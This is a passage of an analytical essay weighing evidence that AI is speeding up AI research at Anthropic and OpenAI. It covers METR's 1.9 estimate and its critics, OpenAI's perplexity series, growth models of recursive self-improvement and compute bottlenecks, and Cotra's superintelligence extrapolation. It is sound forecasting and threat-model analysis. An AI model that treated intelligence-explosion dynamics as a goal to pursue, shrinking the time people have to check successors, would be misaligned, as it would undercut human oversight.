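where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the stage before rises by 1%. If θ is one half, the limit is 1.26. This is lower than the factor of 2 from Amdahl's law because it assumes that people spend no more effort on the later stage than before, whereas Amdahl's law lets them use the time they save on coding.

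An elasticity of 0.25 is also well below the minimum of 0.5 that Kwa considers plausible at Anthropic. In his equations, a value that low would mean that coding had become about 270 times faster and that researchers spent less than 2% of their time on it. That is implausible, so either research at Anthropic is less prone to bottlenecks than ordinary software, or much of the added code is worth less than Kwa's method assumes. A script that answers a research question is useful even if nobody releases it, but a 17-fold increase in lines that yields 1.3 times as many releases is a reason to be wary of any measure based on line counts.

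## Whether AI has made progress at the two companies faster

One approach is to measure researchers' productivity and estimate what their extra output is worth. Another is to check whether the models are improving faster than they used to, and then look for the cause. METR took the second approach at Anthropic, using data that the company does not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI.

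### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents, and the history of Anthropic's training efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members, though some sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

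Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It also needs a company's permission to do this kind of study, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR did not expect this result. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends so much on computing power. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's summary, adds that the team still disagrees. Most people who worked on the project accept a figure of about two, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

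Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR was allowed to disclose that the company had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but left the overall conclusions in place. Therefore, the main number that outsiders can examine is the one based on test scores.

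### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. If each model's score is plotted against its date, the points rise along one line until October 2025 and along a steeper one afterwards. METR's estimate is the ratio of the two slopes:

acceleration = (points a year after October 2025) / (points a year before)

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader's reworking of METR's chart, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15. Anthropic therefore gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it.

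The index is designed so that a steady rise represents exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can do. Under the forecasters' rule, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If that rule also holds for the AECI, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and 29 points a year means one about every two months. Nobody has confirmed that the rule still holds at the new pace.

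Anthropic had already reported some acceleration in its system cards, the technical documents published with its models. It reported a figure of 1.5 or more in September in the card for Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a later and smaller model. METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. They don't seem to be far ahead of the public models. Two of the unreleased models on the chart share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The unreleased models are useful mainly because they add recent points to a line that has few.

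METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for scatter in the data but does not account for uncertainty about the method. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Nearly all were close to two, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Including other developers' models had a larger effect, reducing the estimate to 1.4.

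### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

More computing power could also explain the acceleration, but only if its growth sped up, say from fourfold to tenfold a year. Anthropic trains its models with far more compute every year, and did so before October 2025 as well. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold every year throughout and that each fourfold increase adds 7 points. Compute then contributes 7 points a year to both slopes and can't explain why the second is steeper. METR saw the figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

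This also means that the rest of Anthropic's work must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. For illustration, if half of the old pace came from larger training runs and that half has not changed, algorithmic progress must now be 2.8 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9. Any other substantial contribution from training compute, if unchanged, would also require algorithmic progress to have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9.

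METR also considered whether a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single research breakthrough caused the acceleration. Any of these might have started it, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted a year. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas. One described finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. Claude still helps mostly as an assistant, though METR saw early signs of it doing research on its own. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported much larger speed-ups, but METR gives these polls very little weight.

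The timing is less convincing than it first looks. The line bends in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model takes months to develop, so one released that November can't have benefited much from a tool its developers had only just received. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, other causes bent the line first, and AI replaced them just in time to keep it steep. That is possible, but it is a more complicated explanation than AI causing the bend.

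METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's effect depends on whether the causes add or multiply. If they add, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the pace would be 1.72 times the old one with AI as the only new cause and 1.18 times without AI. If they multiply, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and everything else by a factor of 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14.

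| Total acceleration | Due to AI alone, if causes add | Due to AI alone, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

Adding instead of multiplying makes little difference unless the total is near the top of METR's range. The total and the 80% figure matter much more.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments need computing too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, to the computing available for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing, since they would otherwise have to wait to test their extra ideas. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles the computing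 to match. The extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46 and the extra computing by 1.37, so together they double it. Labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also finds that AI's share is below half.

Anthropic's accounts fit his view. The company's computing costs, excluding those for serving customers, rose about fivefold in a year, although that figure includes final training runs. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift also fits. With no extra computing for experiments, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would make algorithmic progress only 1.66 times as fast. If training runs accounted for half of the earlier pace, overall progress would be 1.33 times as fast as before, well short of METR's 1.9. If computing for experiments had also grown 2.5-fold, algorithmic progress would be 2.5 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast.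 So AI help at the level Kwa estimates could nearly explain METR's result, but only with much more hardware.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "due to AI" has two meanings here. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because its agents could use it, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, and 80% is a reasonable figure. The lower share is the relevant one for predicting what would happen if Anthropic kept its agents but could not expand its experiments.

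### One large training run

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. The Mythos models came from a much bigger training run than earlier models did, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. When he treats that jump separately, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The difference arises because a straight line fitted across a sudden jump counts the jump as faster progress. At the old rate, Anthropic would have gained about 15 points in the year after October 2025, but it gained about 29. At 1.4 times the old rate it would have gained 21, so Ord's reading implies a jump of about 8 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because the computing power used to train models increases in large steps, and a step can fall in the second period even if average growth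 is the same in both.

The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump with no acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support that explanation, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule it out because they kept improving quickly after the first Mythos. A jump followed by faster progress is harder to rule out. In dprkay's redrawn charts, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well.

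Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the evidence it can't show made it take the doubling more seriously. This fairly answers the charge that METR misread a chart, but outsiders still can't tell whether 1.4 or 1.9 is right. Scores from more models would help them decide, because a lasting doubling predicts about 29 more points over the next year, while Ord's reading predicts about 21 unless there is another unusually large run.

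### A slow start

The ratio also depends on the earlier slope, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the industry's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025, and Epoch's ordinary index shows it without any internal data. Each company has doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

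This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It also fits Epoch's finding that the best available score rose no faster in 2026 than in 2025. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. If a normal pace for a company in Anthropic's position was 20 points a year rather than 15, the acceleration would be 1.45. To explain the comparison with rivals, METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

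Anthropic released a reasoning model earlier than this account suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, eight months before the line bends. The company may not have done reinforcement learning on a large scale until later. METR had data on reinforcement learning and could have checked this, but the answer is not in the public text.

Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data before he wrote about computing. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced, 80,000 Hours reports. In his later article, he accepts that Anthropic has sped up and disputes only the cause. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it supports a figure of 1.4 about as well as 1.9, and a company that is catching up would show much of the same pattern.

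### Easy marking and missing evidence

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, because the AECI consists mostly of tests with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before on those tests but no faster at deciding what to research. METR replies that the index can also understate progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not sped up much, yet models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test can't show acceleration once models score near the maximum. This makes the index a poor guide in both directions, but it doesn't show that progress on messier work has doubled in speed, which nobody has measured.

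Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the company's policy on AI risk, defended the redactions on the day the assessment appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off, but says the company is still weighing it. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

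His reason is plausible. Evidence about why research has sped up largely describes what works, so the passages most useful to a sceptic would also be the most useful to a competitor. But the company chose what to remove while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a doubled pace is attractive to investors. A doubled pace is also awkward for a company whose chief executive has just called for a slowdown, so it isn't clear whether any bias would be towards overstating or understating it. KSL reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report, issued in August, had understated the acceleration.

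Despite the redactions, outsiders can partly test the 1.9, one of METR's two main numbers, because most of the models behind it are public and other people have scored them. They have almost no way to test the other number, the 80%. Even full publication might not have settled whether the 80% is right. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

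### OpenAI's perplexity series

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the best way to follow progress in AI is to measure how well models predict text after pretraining, before any of the later training that makes them useful. The measure is called perplexity. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

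log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

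GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), GPT-4 had about 0.91 (2.5), and the newest models are below 0.8 (about 2.2). These differences look small for such different models. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression, so most of the improvement probably comes from a minority of difficult tokens. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics after an upgrade.

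The series covers 13 models, with much faster improvement from model to model among the later ones. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is large mainly because the first slope is close to zero, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, or that progress at OpenAI has sped up more than at Anthropic. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, but nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which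 this measure leaves out. The recent pace isn't unheard of either. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, released within about a year of each other, would take six months at the 2026 rate.

Benchmark scores show no comparable change. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen at close to the rate that Epoch found for the best models since 2024. If pretraining has sped up sevenfold and the index's rate of increase has barely changed, either better pretraining is replacing gains that used to come from later training, or its benefits don't yet show up in benchmark scores.

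Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 90 tokens instead of 100, the same total uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. This could have made the first slope too flat by hiding progress before 2026, but it wouldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Since the sample is all code, the later models may also have improved more on it than on other text, for example if OpenAI added more programs to the training data.

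Pachocki gives AI a smaller role in explaining the fall than METR does in its account of Anthropic. In a footnote to his article, he attributes the steep drop in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He expects it to contribute more, and warns that it could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

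Other companies could take the same measurement on the same code, as Microsoft has for its own base model. It got 0.819, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Comparisons between companies would still be rough, because tokenizers and training data differ. They also wouldn't show how much of the progress was due to AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had only OpenAI's published figures to work from, and no outside group is known to have had the access at OpenAI that METR had at Anthropic. OpenAI's statement that its pretraining gains were "partly" due to AI is the only public estimate of AI's share in them, and it gives no number.

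## Whether a speed-up would feed on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. That is consistent with two scenarios. In the first, AI has given the company a one-time speed-up, so its models gained about 29 index points in the past year instead of 15 and will gain about 29 again in the next. In the second, better models speed up the research again, and the models gain perhaps 50 points next year, most of them late in the year. Rodriguez describes how the second scenario would work in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Each model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and the company has less time to check that it is safe before putting it to work. The argument's fourth premise is that progress will compound in this way.

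AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of its own successors by 1%, but a feedback loop alone isn't enough for progress to compound. Each round of improvement must also help the next round more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements holds it back.

### A model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. The simplest model is

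growth rate of S = c × E^a × S^(−b)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people or agents working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay, predicts that this repetition will grow as a company assigns more agents to a problem. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

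If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and AI raises research effort fourfold but no further, S at first grows 2.3 times as fast as before. By the time S is a little over five times its starting level, the remaining ideas are so much harder to find that growth is back to its old rate. A company that wants to stay at the faster pace therefore has to keep adding effort.

Suppose that AI supplies all the effort and runs on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the chips do twice as much research, so E doubles too, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a−b). With the same exponents, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 7%. If a is only 0.35, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%. Growth speeds up only if the ratio r = a/b exceeds 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

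| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.35, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for all ten | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |

With r at 1.2, growth would be an "explosion" in the mathematical sense, since S would reach infinity after about seven and a half years if nothing stopped it. But it would start slowly, with the first ten doublings saving only 15 months compared with steady growth.

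*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research nonprofit Forethought, makes the same point with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first two papers double their efficiency, so the chips that ran one researcher can now run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes six weeks, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

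Even a speed-up that fizzles could bring dramatic progress, because full automation might begin with a big jump in effort. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. The doublings slow down more sharply than in the table because Forethought sets a to 1. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on r, and how quickly it does so depends on a − b.

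### Estimates of r

A field's history gives an estimate of r. If its software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra researchers only just made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, r is the number of times the software doubled for each doubling of research effort.

Forethought relies on Epoch AI's estimates of r. For computer vision, Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Forethought also cites a preliminary finding by Epoch that r is at least as high for language models as for vision. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1 and that AI research could therefore sustain an explosion without new hardware.

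That conclusion is less certain than the list of estimates suggests. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, though their average ability may have changed as the field grew. The vision estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, but the model depends on the computing power needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Forethought acknowledges both problems. It also argues that the estimates leave out new abilities, and that including them would raise r. The range for vision extends below 1, so the data don't settle whether a speed-up would feed on itself.

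In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumption that growth will keep accelerating. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers needed about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of their chips in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in what computers can do, such as how well they play chess.

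The chip example supports him less than it seems to. Density doubled about twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. That gives an r of nearly 5, so if chips had been able to research their own successors, progress would have sped up enormously. Diminishing returns can still allow an explosion if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

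His point about linear gains is harder to answer. The model assumes that doubling S doubles research effort. That is true by definition if S only makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and if more copies are as good as more people. If a company instead uses its better methods to train a more capable AI, it gets a few more points on a capabilities index. How much more research those points will produce has to be measured, because the model doesn't specify it.

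### Whether experiments would run short of computing

Better software doesn't produce more chips, and a million AI researchers without enough compute for their experiments would spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labour and experiment compute. If σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. If it is low, they soon run out of useful work.

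The table shows how total research effort changes when a company has far more labour but no more computing, assuming the two started out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a limit. At a σ of 0.5, that limit is twice the original effort, and ten times the labour gets the company most of the way there.

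Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying much more computing per employee, and these companies did. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible if r is above 1.

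However, the companies' largest models were growing at the same time, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing. Each such experiment became more expensive even though computing got cheaper, and the companies kept spending more on them relative to staff. This calculation puts σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more large experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make new ideas so much easier to find that a fixed staff of human researchers would set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

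The data can't show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. By contrast, Epoch estimates that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

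The second version looks closer to how the companies describe their work. The method from Anthropic's AI-run safety project, for instance, did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Forethought responds to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. But the companies have also used better algorithms to train more capable models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if an improvement helps experiments and final runs equally, the ratio between them stays the same. A company could break that pattern by holding the size of its best model fixed for a while and exploring more ideas at that size.

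Even the middle case, where σ is 1, makes the condition for an explosion much harder to meet. Only the labour part of research effort then grows with S, so r must be multiplied by labour's weight. Greenblatt's formula sets this weight at 0.55. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same kind of growth equation for technology in general, takes 0.7 from labour's share of R&D spending. An r of 1.2 then falls to 0.66 or 0.84, so growth slows down instead of speeding up. Epoch's 1.4 for vision becomes 0.77 or 0.98. Part of that 1.4 was presumably due to computing, since researchers had more and more of it during the years Epoch studied.

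Better models also bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, which is a feedback loop too. Worldwide AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But this loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software, because it depends on factories, power stations and planning permission.

### Data, training time and judgement

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers diminishing returns, costly experiments and the need to retrain models from scratch, and concludes that none is decisive. Data could be another limit. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered pretraining text. Filtering probably gives only a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning tasks look easier to keep producing, because AI systems can help design them, at least where a program can check the answer.

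Training time limits how quickly AI can improve itself. In Forethought's hypothetical intelligence explosion, the tenth doubling takes less than five days, while pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months. Some improvements don't need a new model, and better methods can shorten training, so Forethought expects the delay to slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that capabilities can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. Even if every generation took four months, growth could still be faster than exponential, provided that each generation was a bigger step than the last.

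Research judgement may be the hardest limit to assess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing aside and divides software progress into two kinds. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers on each chip, while capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so ten times as many agents help little if they all have to wait for a person to decide what to try next. Making Claude cheaper to run therefore speeds up the loop less than it would if Claude could already choose experiments well. People at both companies still choose most of the experiments.

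### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried in September to measure the current loop, in which people still do part of the work. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

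Their condition is a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as algorithms improve)

The return to research, r, is estimated at exactly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling every year. The last number, 6.5, comes from Epoch's data and means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The middle number must then be at least 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise the company's research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

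To estimate how close Anthropic was, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the start of that period, and use the staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift for the end. On those figures, uplift grew about 9% per point, a bit over half of what a self-sustaining loop requires, even with a generous estimate of uplift. They add that the gain per point has probably been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

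The result depends heavily on r, the return to research. At 9% per point, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, so the loop would sustain itself if r were above 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research inputs only tripled over the same period, r would be about 2.1, which is already above that threshold. But inputs may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, r is below 2.1.

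In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also written in September, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. A lower estimate of uplift removes much of this gap. If Anthropic's researchers got 2.5 times as much done, as Kwa estimates, instead of four times as much, and labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, the gain per point falls from 9% to about 3%. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger, the low end of Naam's range.

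Naam expects AI to come to improve itself without people, but thinks it will still face diminishing returns and won't run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his case is that agents remain unreliable at real research. On OpenAI tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's agents succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and a self-running research programme would have to chain together a great many such tasks. This is good evidence that AI can't yet run the loop alone, but weaker evidence about whether the loop would speed up once AI could. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

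For its assessment of Anthropic, published in November, METR used evidence that neither Naam nor Cunningham and colleagues had. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, and METR says it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz notes with regret. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR thinks the pace "could, by default, accelerate further".

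METR's finding should lower confidence that a shortage of computing will soon halt Anthropic's progress. It is weaker evidence for compounding, because progress can continue for 12 months, even at double the old pace, without getting any faster. A year of acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that are easy to check and then has little left to improve there. For example, code that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can be made at most twice as fast. Once those gains ran out, progress would slow again unless AI had also learned to improve the other parts, such as the basic design of the network.

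### Cotra's extrapolation

The fastest scenario based on METR's report is by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled and infers how much AI must be helping its researchers.

1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so for overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
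2. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift at around 10.
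4. As models improve further, they will speed up researchers even more, and progress will accelerate again. If this compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

An uplift of 10 would mean that every researcher at Anthropic does ten days' work, including thinking and reading, each day. Cotra finds this number surprisingly close to the 12 that staff gave in polls. But METR gives those polls little weight, and the calculation assumes that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. If it has, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller uplift would be enough.

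The first three steps are calculations about the present, but they also suggest that the next doubling would take much more labour. Suppose, for simplicity, that algorithms and training compute each supplied half of the old pace. Doubling the pace then requires algorithmic progress 3 times as fast, which takes 9 times the labour. Quadrupling it requires algorithmic progress 7 times as fast and 49 times the labour, even if new ideas get no harder to find. How soon that could happen depends on how quickly uplift grows. The uplift that staff reported doubled from 6 to 12 in a few months, and if it kept doubling every four months, it would rise from 9 to 49 in about ten months. Cotra's timetable is therefore possible on her own assumptions, but only if uplift keeps growing that fast.

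The extrapolation assumes that better models will keep adding to research faster than ideas get harder to find and experiments run short of computing. METR's report supports her starting point far better than it supports this assumption. The polls don't show that the gain in uplift per point is rising, either. At the recent pace, Anthropic's models gain about ten AECI points in four months, so a doubling of uplift over that time is about 7% per point, no better than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues found insufficient. AECI and ECI points may not be equivalent, and the polls are poor data, so the true figure could still be 15%.

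METR fitted a straight line to Anthropic's scores since October 2025, which gives the average pace over the year but doesn't show whether the pace rose during it. Successive estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9 as newer models were added. Accelerating progress could explain that rise, but so could a few noisy scores around a steady trend. The estimate would stay near 1.9 after another year at the present pace, but would rise well above that within months if the speed-up compounded.

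## The companies' own warning thresholds, and which have been crossed

Another year of test scores would show whether Anthropic's progress is compounding, but the company would have trained several more models by then. Both companies have therefore set warning thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or acceleration at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. In November 2026, the companies disclosed, a week apart, that each had crossed one of its thresholds for AI-driven research.

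### Anthropic's threshold

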